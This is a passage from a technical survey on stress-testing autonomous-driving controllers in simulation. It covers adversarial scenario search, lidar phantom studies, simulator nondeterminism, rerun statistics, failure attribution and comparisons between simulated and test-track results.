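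Finding the most likely failures becomes less useful as the controller improves. If a controller copes with the cut-ins at 20 and 10 metres, its most likely remaining failure may be a cut-in at just under 8 metres, where braking cannot prevent a collision. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the basic method tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the search. Lee's differential version looks for runs in which one system fails and another does not, which is good evidence that the failure was avoidable. Developers can also use it to find what a new version of the controller has made worse.

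The results depend heavily on the probability model. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives another car a 1 in 1,000 chance at each 0.18-second step of slowing by an extra 3 m/s². The steps are independent, so the probability of six in a row, or about a second of firm braking, is $10^{-18}$. Real drivers who start braking usually continue for a while, so the true figure must be vastly higher. The paper uses these values for simplicity and recommends using real driving data instead.

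Their method produces many failures instead of a single likeliest one. If $v(s)$ is the probability of an eventual crash from state $s$, the tester draws each disturbance $x$ with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Suppose an undisturbed step has a probability of 0.976 and leaves a 0.01% chance of a crash, while a burst of speed has a probability of 0.01 and raises that chance to 5%. Of these two, the tester would draw the burst of speed 84% of the time. With the exact $v$, every run ends in a crash, and likelier crashes appear more often.

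Calculating $v$ is difficult. Each vehicle in their simulation has 900 possible states, so a pair has 810,000 and five vehicles have about 600 trillion. They therefore solved the problem for pairs and trained a network to combine the answers. The calculation also assumes that the ego vehicle's behavior depends only on a few numbers per vehicle, which is doubtful for a controller that reads images. The reinforcement-learning version does not need that assumption, and *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) extends it to detailed simulators that take a lot of computing time.

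### Changing the lidar scan along with the traffic

Koren and colleagues' car received the pedestrians' positions with some noise added. A lidar-driven controller receives only scans, so if a tester moves a recorded van 5 metres to the left and leaves the scan alone, the van is still in its old place as far as the controller is concerned. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, edited the scans to match the altered traffic:

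1. Choose a vehicle near the ego vehicle in a recorded drive, and change its acceleration and the curvature of its path. A bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front and one rear wheel, turns these changes into a path that a car could follow.
2. Delete the lidar points on the vehicle's old position, and fill the empty area behind it with simulated background.
3. Add simulated points for the vehicle in its new position, and delete the points it now hides.
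4. Run the driving system on the new scans, score its planned path, and use the score to choose the next change.

This lets the search find failures of perception as well as planning. In one scenario, changing the path of a bus caused the ego vehicle to hit a pedestrian crossing nearby. In another, the ego vehicle hit two pedestrians who were hidden from its lidar, which would not be a problem for a planner that receives everyone's true position.

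Across four driving systems, the average share of scenarios with a collision within five seconds rose from 13.9% to 32.8%. The scenarios were quite specific to the system they were built for. Those built for the simplest system made another system, P3, collide in only 6.8% of cases, compared with 8.5% on the unaltered recordings. A library of old scenarios is therefore not enough, and a tester should search for new ones after retraining a controller.

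These were open-loop tests of single five-second plans, so some of the collisions might not have happened if the system had been able to replan.

To keep the scenarios fair, Wang and colleagues did not allow the altered vehicle to collide with the ego vehicle on its recorded path, so the human's original drive is always a safe solution. But if the human had continued at a steady 20 m/s, this rule would exclude all three cut-ins in the table, including the ordinary one at 20 metres. More generally, it excludes every scenario in which the driver has to do something the human did not.

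### Calculating how to cause a collision

AdvSim's search uses only the score of each attempt. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) calculates which changes to the traffic would bring a collision closer. In a bicycle model, a car's position is a smooth function of its earlier steering and acceleration, so calculus gives the effect of each command on each later position. For example, an extra 1 m/s² for a quarter of a second makes a car 0.25 m/s faster and puts it about a metre further along four seconds later. If the car would otherwise pass a metre behind the ego vehicle, the calculation shows which commands to adjust and by how much.

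The method minimises a cost with three parts:

$$C = \phi_{\text{ego}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{adv}} + \gamma\,\phi_{\text{road}}.$$

Here $\phi_{\text{ego}}$ is the average distance between the ego vehicle and the car that stays closest to it, $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ penalises the other cars for coming too close to each other, and $\phi_{\text{road}}$ penalises them for leaving the road.

Changing the traffic changes what the controller observes, and therefore how it drives. Hanselmann and colleagues left this effect out of the gradient, so their method works with CARLA's cameras and lidar, which gradients cannot pass through. They reran the whole scenario after each adjustment so that the controller could still react to the new traffic.

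With 180 seconds of computing time per route, the gradient-based method caused a collision in 82.5% of cases on 80 routes with one, two or four other cars. The best method without gradients caused collisions in 68.3%. When the gradient-based method also computed gradients through the controller, the extra computation lowered its collision rate to 75.8%. Random search reached 66.7%, so this controller, which received a true map of its surroundings, was easy to make crash. TransFuser, which reads camera and lidar data, also crashed in at least 80% of the scenarios with four other cars, though it had crashed on fewer than 20% of routes with hand-written scenarios.

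A rule-based expert that knew everyone's true position failed to solve about a fifth of the scenarios. Many of the solvable ones were fragile. After further training on ordinary driving alone, the map-driven controller crashed in only 57.1% of held-out scenarios that had all previously made it crash. The other cars in these scenarios now followed fixed paths, so a small change in driving style could be enough to miss them. The controller's collision rate at busy junctions went from 17.5% to 19.5%, so it had not become safer in general. Training on the generated scenarios as well cut the crash rate in the held-out scenarios to 28.6% and the collision rate at junctions to 8.1%. The improvement at the junctions is the best evidence that the method had found real weaknesses.

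### Searching inside a model of normal traffic

A bicycle model rules out impossible motion but still allows much driving that no person would do. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces STRIVE, a method that uses a network trained on recorded traffic. The network represents each road user's future movement as a short list of numbers and can turn any such list back into a path. Lists close to those from recorded traffic produce normal driving, so STRIVE searches over the lists instead of the paths and penalises unusual ones. It can adjust every vehicle in the scene, so the tester does not have to decide in advance which one will cause the crash.

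A strong penalty on strange behaviour makes it hard for the search to produce any crash, because the recordings contain none. Rempe and colleagues therefore almost remove the penalty for the vehicle closest to a collision. The surrounding traffic stays normal, but the vehicle that causes the crash has the most freedom to behave strangely, and it might well cut in at 6 metres. They then search for a path that would have let the ego vehicle avoid the crash, to identify the scenarios that have no solution. They tested only planners with perfect perception.

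### Building the threat and the escape together

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, construct the danger and the way out at the same time. They start from a recorded drive that they have rebuilt with Gaussian splats:

1. Choose a point on the ego vehicle's recorded path, 5 to 15 seconds ahead.
2. Choose a recorded vehicle that the cameras captured from enough sides to render it in its new position.
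3. Use a path planner called Hybrid A* to find a route by which that vehicle can reach the chosen point at 15 to 30 km/h, and time it to arrive together with the ego vehicle.
4. Find an escape for the ego vehicle, either a swerve that later rejoins the route or a stop. Reject a moving head-on threat if there is no room to swerve.
5. Render the camera images, repair their flaws with another network, and remove bad scenarios with automatic checks and by eye.

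They attempted 1,060 scenarios from 53 drives and found a feasible path for the threat in 979. They selected 259 varied ones for rendering, and 188 passed the final checks. Each accepted scenario took about 19.5 minutes of processing, mostly to reconstruct the street.

Requiring an escape path rules out the cut-in at 6 metres and keeps the other two, as a tester would want. But Hybrid A* uses a simplified model of how cars move, so a real car may not be able to follow every escape path. One automatic check also requires a detector to find the threatening vehicle in the images. That makes sense for training data, but it removes scenes in which the controller would fail because it missed the vehicle.

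The researchers trained two camera-driven planners on 100 of the scenarios, mixed with ordinary driving, then tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark that puts them on a collision course in reconstructed streets. Over 2,000 runs per model, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. UniAD had seemed to improve greatly in open-loop tests, where its collision rate three seconds ahead fell from 9.6% to 3.6%.

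SparseDrive's result may somewhat overstate its performance, because the researchers reported the version from the second of five rounds of training, which did best in closed-loop tests. SparseDrive's error on ordinary recordings also grew, from 0.95 to 1.62 metres at three seconds.

CriticalScenes aims the threat at the human driver's recorded path and does not adapt it to the controller under test. Testers can therefore use the same scenarios to compare several controllers, but a controller that drives more slowly than the human did may arrive after the danger has passed.

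### Traffic that reacts

When a simulated car on a fixed path cuts in, a near miss can become a crash because the car does not speed up or pull back, as a human driver might on noticing that the car behind is not slowing down. In *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which the other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle drives from rendered images.

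The networks that control the other vehicles first learned to imitate recorded drivers, then trained in closed loop with NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 as the ego vehicle. The reward compares their reactions with recorded ones on three measures: the time to collision when the reaction starts, the strongest acceleration or braking, and the relative speed at the end. If a range of values accounts for 20% of recorded reactions but only 5% of simulated ones, another simulated reaction in that range receives a reward of $\log(0.20/0.05) \approx 1.4$ before weighting. Colliding or leaving the road reduces the reward.

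In 288 difficult scenarios, the new traffic differed from recorded behaviour by 85% less than traffic from World Engine, an earlier system. World Engine's vehicles sped up or braked about twice as hard as real ones, with a median peak of 4.7 m/s² against 2.3. Traffic like that can hide a controller's mistakes, because a careless lane change does no harm if the driver behind always brakes in time. However, the new traffic still had a collision rate of 9.7%, compared with 3.5% in the recordings, so a tester has to check who caused each crash.

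Hu and colleagues also made the brake lights and indicators match what each vehicle was about to do. This changed Alpamayo's path by more than 10 centimetres in 24.3% of the scenarios. The experiment did not establish whether Alpamayo drove more safely, but a simulated car that cuts in without indicating is a different test from one that indicates.

This traffic is designed to be realistic. Hu and colleagues leave training it to exploit a controller's weaknesses for future work. Until then, a tester could use it to rerun failures found when the other vehicle followed a fixed path, and discard those that disappear when the other driver reacts.

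### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can turn a request such as "a van cuts in and brakes at a junction" into a program. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCASim*, the model receives the request together with similar examples from a library based on recorded junction traffic. It writes a description of the road, the starting positions and the behaviour of each vehicle, which another step converts into Python code for a simulator. Other parts of the system then test the result:

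| Question | How PCASim answers it |
|---|---|
| Which vehicles and manoeuvres does the request call for? | The language model decides. |
| Does the description match the request? | The model checks its own work, and a vote selects the most consistent of several drafts. |
| Does the scenario run? | The simulator executes the code. |
| Can the other vehicle cause a crash? | Reinforcement learning trains it to do so. |
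| Can the ego vehicle escape? | Reinforcement learning trains the ego vehicle against the other vehicle, whose behaviour is now fixed. |

The trained attackers caused a collision in 70.8% of runs, and training the ego vehicle reduced this to 39.9%. A better driver could therefore have avoided many of the crashes. The rest may have been unavoidable, or the ego vehicle may not have learned enough. PCASim adds successful escapes to its library, and each one proves that a safe run exists for its scenario, at least in that simulator.

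The checks on the text also seem to help. The full system scored 80.2 out of 100 for description quality, compared with 64.8 without the vote and the check against the request, but the test set had only six scenes. The simulator uses simplified vehicle motion and has no cameras or lidar, so testing a sensor-driven controller would require moving the scenarios to a simulator such as CARLA.

Zhang and colleagues describe several related systems. ChatScene retrieves and writes code, runs it, and adjusts the values that affect whether a collision happens. Text2Scenario converts text into OpenSCENARIO but does not check the result in a closed loop.

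A language model asked for a dangerous cut-in might choose a gap of either 6 or 10 metres, and the text would not show that a collision is unavoidable at the shorter gap. It is safer to have the model choose the road, vehicles and manoeuvre but give the gaps and speeds as ranges. A solver can then reject impossible combinations, a search can choose values from the ranges, and the simulator can determine whether the controller fails.

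### Weather, strange objects and false lidar readings

Weather can also be one of the disturbances in adaptive stress testing. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) altered recorded lidar scans with a physical model of rain, fog and snow. They searched for sequences of disturbances that would make software lose track of other road users or mispredict their paths. Sequences matter because such software uses several past scans and may recover from a single bad one. Their method found likely failures with smaller disturbances than the baseline methods used.

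Likelihood is less useful for strange objects, since nobody has good figures for how often drivers encounter a mattress or a trampoline on the road. Paired runs like those in Fail2Drive can still show whether an object's strangeness caused a failure.

Reflections or deliberate attacks can also make lidar report objects that do not exist and miss ones that do. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) altered real driving recordings to simulate such attacks and ran nine object detectors on them. The detectors that scored best on normal data were better at finding vehicles whose lidar points had been largely removed, but they also detected phantom vehicles more often.

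CenterPoint, the weakest detector on normal data, reported the phantom 32% of the time in the hardest test with a stationary phantom, and MSF-8f, one of the strongest, reported it 54% of the time. In one of the tests with hidden vehicles, CenterPoint missed 77% of them and PTT, the strongest detector, missed 50%. In another, every detector missed at least 94%. A detector that combined camera and lidar data made these errors about as often as many lidar-only detectors. Discarding low-confidence detections would not solve the problem, because most detectors assigned high confidence to at least a fifth of the phantoms they reported.

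Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is a common training practice, in which engineers paste recorded vehicles into other scans to provide more examples. The pasted vehicles can end up where a real lidar could not have recorded them, so a detector may learn to accept vehicles in such places. The evidence for this is indirect. When the researchers gave one detector a memory of which areas had been occupied, it found more of the hidden vehicles but also reported more phantoms in most tests, which suggests that a lack of memory was not the cause.

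ATLAS tests detectors on simulated attacks, without real attack hardware or a car that responds. In closed loop, the detector may find a missed vehicle in time for the controller to brake, or a phantom may cause an emergency stop in fast traffic. Such a stop violates a rule against collisions only if another vehicle hits the car from behind. A tester who includes phantoms therefore needs a specification that also forbids hard braking without a real hazard.

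## Checking that a simulated failure is repeatable and would occur on the road

A search can return hundreds of failing runs, and some have little to do with how the controller would drive a real car. A crash may depend on a quirk of timing that never recurs, or on a pedestrian that the simulator rendered badly. Track tests would resolve many of these doubts, but they need a crew and a closed road, so it makes sense to start with the checks that need only a computer, then take to the track only the failures that pass.

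### Rerunning the failure

The easiest check is to run the same scene again. The result can differ even with the same random seed, because random numbers are only one source of variation.

The game engine can also make repeated runs differ. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains that many games set the length of each physics step to the time the previous frame took to draw. A busy computer therefore takes longer steps and calculates slightly different motion. Testers can prevent this by fixing the step length.

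Parallel hardware is harder to control. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. The rounding is repeatable, but a graphics processor splits a sum among many cores, which may finish in a different order on each run. A tiny difference in a network's output changes the steering slightly, and that change can grow in closed loop.

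Some recent controllers also vary by design. They generate plans from random noise, so the same images can lead to different plans unless the tester fixes that noise too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a system whose generative policy can act differently given the same instruction and starting conditions. Older software can also behave inconsistently. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo is not deterministic. The simulator also became slower and less responsive as it ran many tests.

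Chance and colleagues measured the variation at a T-junction in CARLA. They fixed the time step, repeated each of six tests 1,000 times and recorded every road user's position ten times a second. They also ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the processors by up to 95%. The table gives the largest standard deviation of position across the repeats for any road user at any moment.

| Road users | All runs | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
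|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Chance and colleagues recommend keeping the load below 75% and ending each run at the first collision. The cars in their tests followed fixed lists of waypoints, so no learned controller could amplify the differences. But Bulat and colleagues found a similar pattern with learned controllers. The two runs that gave them very different driving scores from identical settings matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics diverged. This variation has little effect on a search that stops at the first collision, but it can greatly change a score that also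 counts later collisions.

Rare deviations are easy to miss. In a pilot experiment, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. A tester who ran only 100 repeats would have a 74% chance of finding no deviation.

Estimates of how often a repeated test changes its outcome vary widely. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning the same test can pass in one run and fail in another. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts the share at 1% to 5% in its own simulated tests, depending on how failure is defined. Some simulators avoid the problem. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which Bulat and colleagues used for their warehouse robot, reproduced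 runs bit for bit on their hardware, so any difference between repeats came from the robot's controller.

### How many reruns are enough

Suppose a search tries 1,000 scenes, and every harmless scene has a 0.5% chance of ending in a crash because of random variation between runs. The search will then report about five crashes that happened by luck. The search picks out scenes because they crashed, so only the reruns, and not the original crash, count as evidence that a scene is different from these five.

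A tester who reruns a harmless scene ten times has a 5% chance of seeing at least one more crash, but only a 0.1% chance of seeing two or more. Two crashes in ten reruns are therefore strong evidence of a real problem, even though the controller passes that scene most of the time.

To estimate how often the scene fails, the tester can use a Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. With $k$ failures in $n$ reruns and $\hat p = k/n$, the 95% interval is

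$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For eight failures in ten reruns, this is $(0.992 \pm 0.314)/1.384$, or 49% to 94%. Other results give these intervals:

| Failures in the reruns | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
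| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |

Ten passes in a row do not show that the controller handles the scene reliably, since it might still fail one run in five. Testers need more reruns to dismiss a failure as a fluke than to confirm it.

The reruns should also include small changes to the scene. A crash that disappears when a parked van moves 5 centimetres may be a real defect, but no track crew could place the van accurately enough to reproduce it. For debugging, however, it helps to fix the seed and the noise and use an otherwise idle computer, so that the engineer can replay the same crash.

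### Finding the part that failed

Once a failure recurs, the tester can look for its cause. Many driving systems consist of separate modules. Perception detects objects, prediction forecasts their paths, planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns the path into steering and braking. The simulator has the true positions of everything, so a tester can replace one module's output with the correct answer and run the scene again:

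| Replacement | Likely culprit if the failure disappears |
|---|---|
| True object positions instead of detected ones | Perception |
| The other road users' actual future paths instead of predicted ones | Prediction |
| A car that follows the planned path exactly | Control |

If the car still crashes with all three replacements in place, the planner is at fault or the scene has no safe solution. The tester should repeat each version several times, because almost any change can make a fragile crash disappear. As a control, the tester can keep the detected objects but shift them by a centimetre or two. If that also prevents the crash, then preventing it with the true positions is little evidence that perception errors caused it.

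This kind of experiment is better evidence than finding an error in a module's log, because most errors do no harm. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) took 100 normal runs of Pylot, a modular driving system, in CARLA and added random errors to one module at a time. Resizing or shifting the detected boxes by up to 20% made 6% of the runs fail, and errors of up to 50% made only 19% fail. Errors of up to half a metre in the predicted paths made 17% of the runs fail, and errors of up to a metre made 45% fail.

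#### Searching for failures of one module

An ordinary search for crashes mostly finds the weaknesses easiest to trigger. Wang and colleagues ran two existing search tools on Pylot and found that several modules had made errors before 47 of the 98 crashes found by one tool and 190 of the 265 found by the other. Such crashes are hard to attribute to a single module. The remaining crashes were spread unevenly across modules, with only five across both tools due to control.

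MoDitector searches for crashes in which only a chosen module goes wrong. It measures each module's error separately:

- **Perception:** how poorly the detected boxes overlap the true ones, with more weight on nearby objects.
- **Prediction:** how far the predicted paths are from the true ones, after shifting the true paths by perception's error so that prediction does not get the blame for it.
- **Planning:** how often the planned path runs into an object's predicted position.
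- **Control:** how far the car's actual position and speed are from the plan.

A crash counts only if the chosen module's error exceeded a threshold shortly before impact and no other module's did. To find such crashes, MoDitector changes the weather and the other road users' routes and speeds, and favours scenarios with a high score

$$\phi = \sum_{t = T - \Delta t}^{T} \big(\delta_t^{\text{chosen}} - \bar{\delta}_t^{\text{others}}\big) - d_{\min},$$

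where $\delta_t^{\text{chosen}}$ is the chosen module's error at time $t$, $\bar{\delta}_t^{\text{others}}$ is the average error of the others, $T$ is the end of the run, $\Delta t$ is the length of the period before it that counts, and $d_{\min}$ is the car's smallest distance to anything else. It makes small changes to scenarios that already score well and large changes to the rest.

Across four starting scenarios, MoDitector found an average of 55.3 crashes due to perception, 75.3 due to prediction, 71.7 due to planning and 14.3 due to control. The best of the other methods found 18.3, 25.3, 34.3 and 7.0.

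These labels depend on how the researchers defined an error. The perception formula gives even a perfect box around a single vehicle an error of 0.5 if the vehicle is halfway to the edge of the sensor's range, so the threshold has to allow for that. The planning measure covers only predicted collisions, so it would miss a planner that drives too fast for the visibility. An error just before a crash may not have caused it, so MoDitector is useful for finding possible causes, which substitution can then confirm.

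Neither method works directly on an end-to-end controller, which has no list of objects to replace. The tester can instead change what the controller observes, for example by swapping a strange object for an ordinary one of the same size, as in Fail2Drive's paired routes. The tester can also keep the physics and change how the simulator draws the scene. If the controller then drives well, the original images are the likely cause, and the next step is to check whether real images would have caused the same mistake.

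Some artefacts are visible in the simulator's log. In one of Bulat and colleagues' left-turn tests, oncoming cars appeared 0.45 seconds apart, and in every run they collided with each other before the ego vehicle arrived. The researchers excluded that test from every score.

### Comparing real and simulated lidar

To check whether simulated lidar misleads a controller, a tester needs real and simulated scans of the same moment. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, recorded twenty 20-second drives on a Californian highway and rebuilt each in a simulator, with every vehicle in its recorded place. They gave the real and simulated scans to the same driving system and compared its outputs. With a perfect simulator, the system would produce the same detections and planned path from both.

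The researchers' basic simulator cast rays at vehicles and streets reconstructed from recordings. With this simulator, the plans differed by 3.22 metres at five seconds ahead. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. In the table, detection agreement is 1 if the system detects the same vehicles in both scans.

| Simulated scans | Detection agreement | Difference between plans |
|---|---|---|
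| Basic simulator | 0.77 | 3.22 m |
| All vehicles frozen during each turn of the lidar | 0.49 | 4.57 m |
| Artist-made models of the other vehicles | 0.68 | 3.41 m |
| Evenly spaced lasers instead of the real pattern | 0.73 | 3.35 m |
| Without the points that the real lidar did not return | 0.75 | 3.30 m |
| With the real lidar's multiple echoes | 0.79 | 2.71 m |
| With distances corrected from the real scan | 0.88 | 1.80 m |
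| With corrected distances and without the unreturned points | 0.93 | 0.92 m |

Freezing the vehicles did the most damage, and nearly all of it came from freezing the other vehicles, which is a strong reason to use short time steps in CARLA. Freezing the ego vehicle made little difference, probably because the driving system received scans that software had already corrected for the ego vehicle's motion.

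Multiple echoes occur when a pulse partly passes through a surface, such as glass or leaves, or bounces off several surfaces on its way back. They made up only about 5% of the points but had a clear effect on the plans. Removing unreturned points helped only when the distances were also correct, although the earlier LiDARsim study had found that removing them made simulated scans better for training. Both results can hold because scans can be good training material without making a finished system behave exactly as it would on real scans.

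The last four rows of the table use information from the real scan, so they help diagnose a simulator but cannot be used for an invented scene. The comparison was also open-loop and limited to highway driving. It could not have revealed the kind of indoor reflections that made Ivanov and colleagues' racing car crash.

Testers who repeat the experiment on their own controller should compare its outputs on real and simulated scans moment by moment, rather than its overall detection scores. In one version of the simulator, the gap between the overall scores grew from 0.047 to 0.056, yet the difference between the plans shrank from 3.22 to 2.50 metres. A detector that misses ten vehicles in the real scans and ten different ones in the simulated scans can get the same overall score on both.

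### When two simulators agree

An invented scene has no real scan to compare against, but the tester can run it in a second simulator. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping network failed on a road in the Donkey and BeamNG simulators but passed on the same road in Udacity. If a failure occurs in several independent simulators, a quirk of one of them is unlikely to be the cause. A failure in only one is doubtful, though that simulator could be the only one that models the relevant detail correctly.

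*NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports a larger comparison between the world model OmniDreams and NVIDIA's reconstruction software NuRec. NVIDIA tested four controllers on 501 recorded scenes for 20 seconds each, once with images from each source. Everything else in the AlpaSim simulator, including the traffic and physics, stayed the same. One controller was a driving model that NVIDIA had built from OmniDreams. The others were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, two cameras and one camera.

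The four controllers ranked in the same order by total rate of collisions and road departures with both sources of images. The model built from OmniDreams had the lowest rate, followed by Alpamayo with four cameras, then two, then one. Four controllers can be ranked in 24 ways, so the match is unlikely to be chance. But it was an easy test, because three of the four were the same model with progressively fewer cameras.

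A preserved ranking also doesn't show the size of any disagreement. *SimFoundry* (2026), a paper on simulators for robots, uses a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each controller, it finds the largest difference in real-world score from any controller that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all controllers. Suppose three controllers really succeed in 90%, 80% and 50% of runs. If the simulator swaps the first two, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, with an average of about 0.07. If it swaps the last two, the average is 0.2 because their real scores are further apart, and a developer choosing between them would pick a much worse controller.

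NVIDIA calls the preserved ranking direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. The argument is that NuRec's images are close to the recordings, and that incidents count only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where NuRec works best. This is reasonable evidence about the images near that path, but it does not show how the four controllers would have driven on those streets, because none of them drove there and the recordings contain only the human driver's run.

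Both tests also used the same simulated traffic and the same model of the car, so an error in either would affect both results equally. The ranking is also based on averages, which don't show whether a controller failed in the same scenes in both tests. If it failed in 35 of the 501 scenes with each source of images, these could be the same 35 scenes or 70 different ones. That overlap matters more than the ranking to a tester who has one particular counterexample.

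### Taking simulated failures to a test track

The most direct check is to stage the scene for a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They scanned part of the site to make a detailed copy for the LGSVL simulator, then tested Apollo 3.5 in the simulator and on the real site. The real car was a Lincoln MKZ that detected obstacles with lidar.

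In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway, then walks on. Three numbers varied: the pedestrian's starting delay (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

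Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 simulated tests, and about 2% violated the specification. They plotted the robustness of each run against the three numbers and found one main cluster of failures. Other failures occurred when the pedestrian started late, but the track equipment could not easily reproduce those. The researchers chose two failing cases (F1 and F2), three passing cases close to failures (M1 to M3), and two passing cases surrounded by other passes (S1 and S2).

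On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so someone started a countdown when the car began to move and triggered the motor by hand. It took about eight people half a day to set up and another half-day to complete around 25 runs. The results of the 23 recorded runs were:

| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
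|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed, one was unsafe. If the simulated result had no bearing on the real one, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among the failing cases less than 1% of the time. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing track tests. But the 95% interval for the share of unsafe runs in the failing cases is wide, at 31% to 86%, and those eight runs cover only two scenes from one cluster.

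M3 had an unsafe run even though the simulated car had kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, farther than in S1. Fremont and colleagues had labelled M3 marginal because similar settings produced failures. In this case, those failures were a better warning than the simulated car's clearance in M3 itself.

The closest distance was also a poor guide to severity. In the run with the collision, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came no closer than 2.06 metres, while in another run they came within 1.58 metres without contact. A car is longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian beside it can be closer to its centre, without contact, than one touching its front. Measuring the distance between the outlines of the car and the pedestrian would have avoided this problem.

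#### How far the paths differed

The dummy's timing was slightly off on the track, so the original simulations did not exactly match the real runs. Fremont and colleagues simulated each of the four runs with accurate GPS recordings five more times, using the actual timing. They compared the paths with the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing. A path that is 1 metre off at one point, or 1 second late throughout, has a distance of 1.

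The real path differed from its simulations by 5.1 to 10.9, while simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1.1 to 3.7. A measure that averages over the whole path gave differences of 0.9 to 1.4 and 0.2 to 0.4, respectively. The simulator was therefore good enough to suggest dangerous scenes, but the researchers concluded that it was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

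The simulated and real tests may have differed for several reasons. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. It also started from a slightly different place, because Apollo would not drive from the correct one. Simulated lidar scans can be less dense than real ones, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two tests. The simulator, LGSVL, was deterministic, so the differences between repeated simulations came from Apollo or its connection to LGSVL.

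Replaying the track data also showed why the car had failed. In the collision, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, its planner switched back and forth between yielding and going first. Testing perception alone would have missed most of these failures.

### A false failure on a Munich street

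The Fremont study tested modular software. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) made a smaller comparison with an end-to-end network that steers from a front camera while a separate program keeps the speed at 20 km/h. The network drove a modified Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. The researchers rebuilt the street in CARLA, including the parked cars, and ran the network there on both CARLA's own images and images rendered with Gaussian splats from the real recording.

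The network completed all three real drives and all three simulated runs with the splat images. With CARLA's images, it failed all three runs after about a fifth of the route, leaving the road twice and hitting a car once. Both simulations used the same map and physics, so the images probably caused the difference. A tester who used only CARLA's images would have reported a failure that did not occur on the real street.

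The splat version still did not accurately reproduce the real drives. Its paths differed from the real ones by up to 2.2 metres and were outside the expected corridor 67% of the time, by half a metre on average. The steering was also smoother than in the real car. These differences would matter on a narrower street or with oncoming traffic.

The experiment shows that better images can remove a false alarm. Because the real car never failed, it does not show that the simulation would reproduce a real failure. Three runs are also very few, since a controller that fails on 60% of drives has a 6% chance of completing three in a row.

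### Why comparisons on real roads are rare

A more convincing check would be to drive several end-to-end controllers through the same dangerous situations on a real road and in a simulator. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites the high cost of road tests as a reason this rarely happens.

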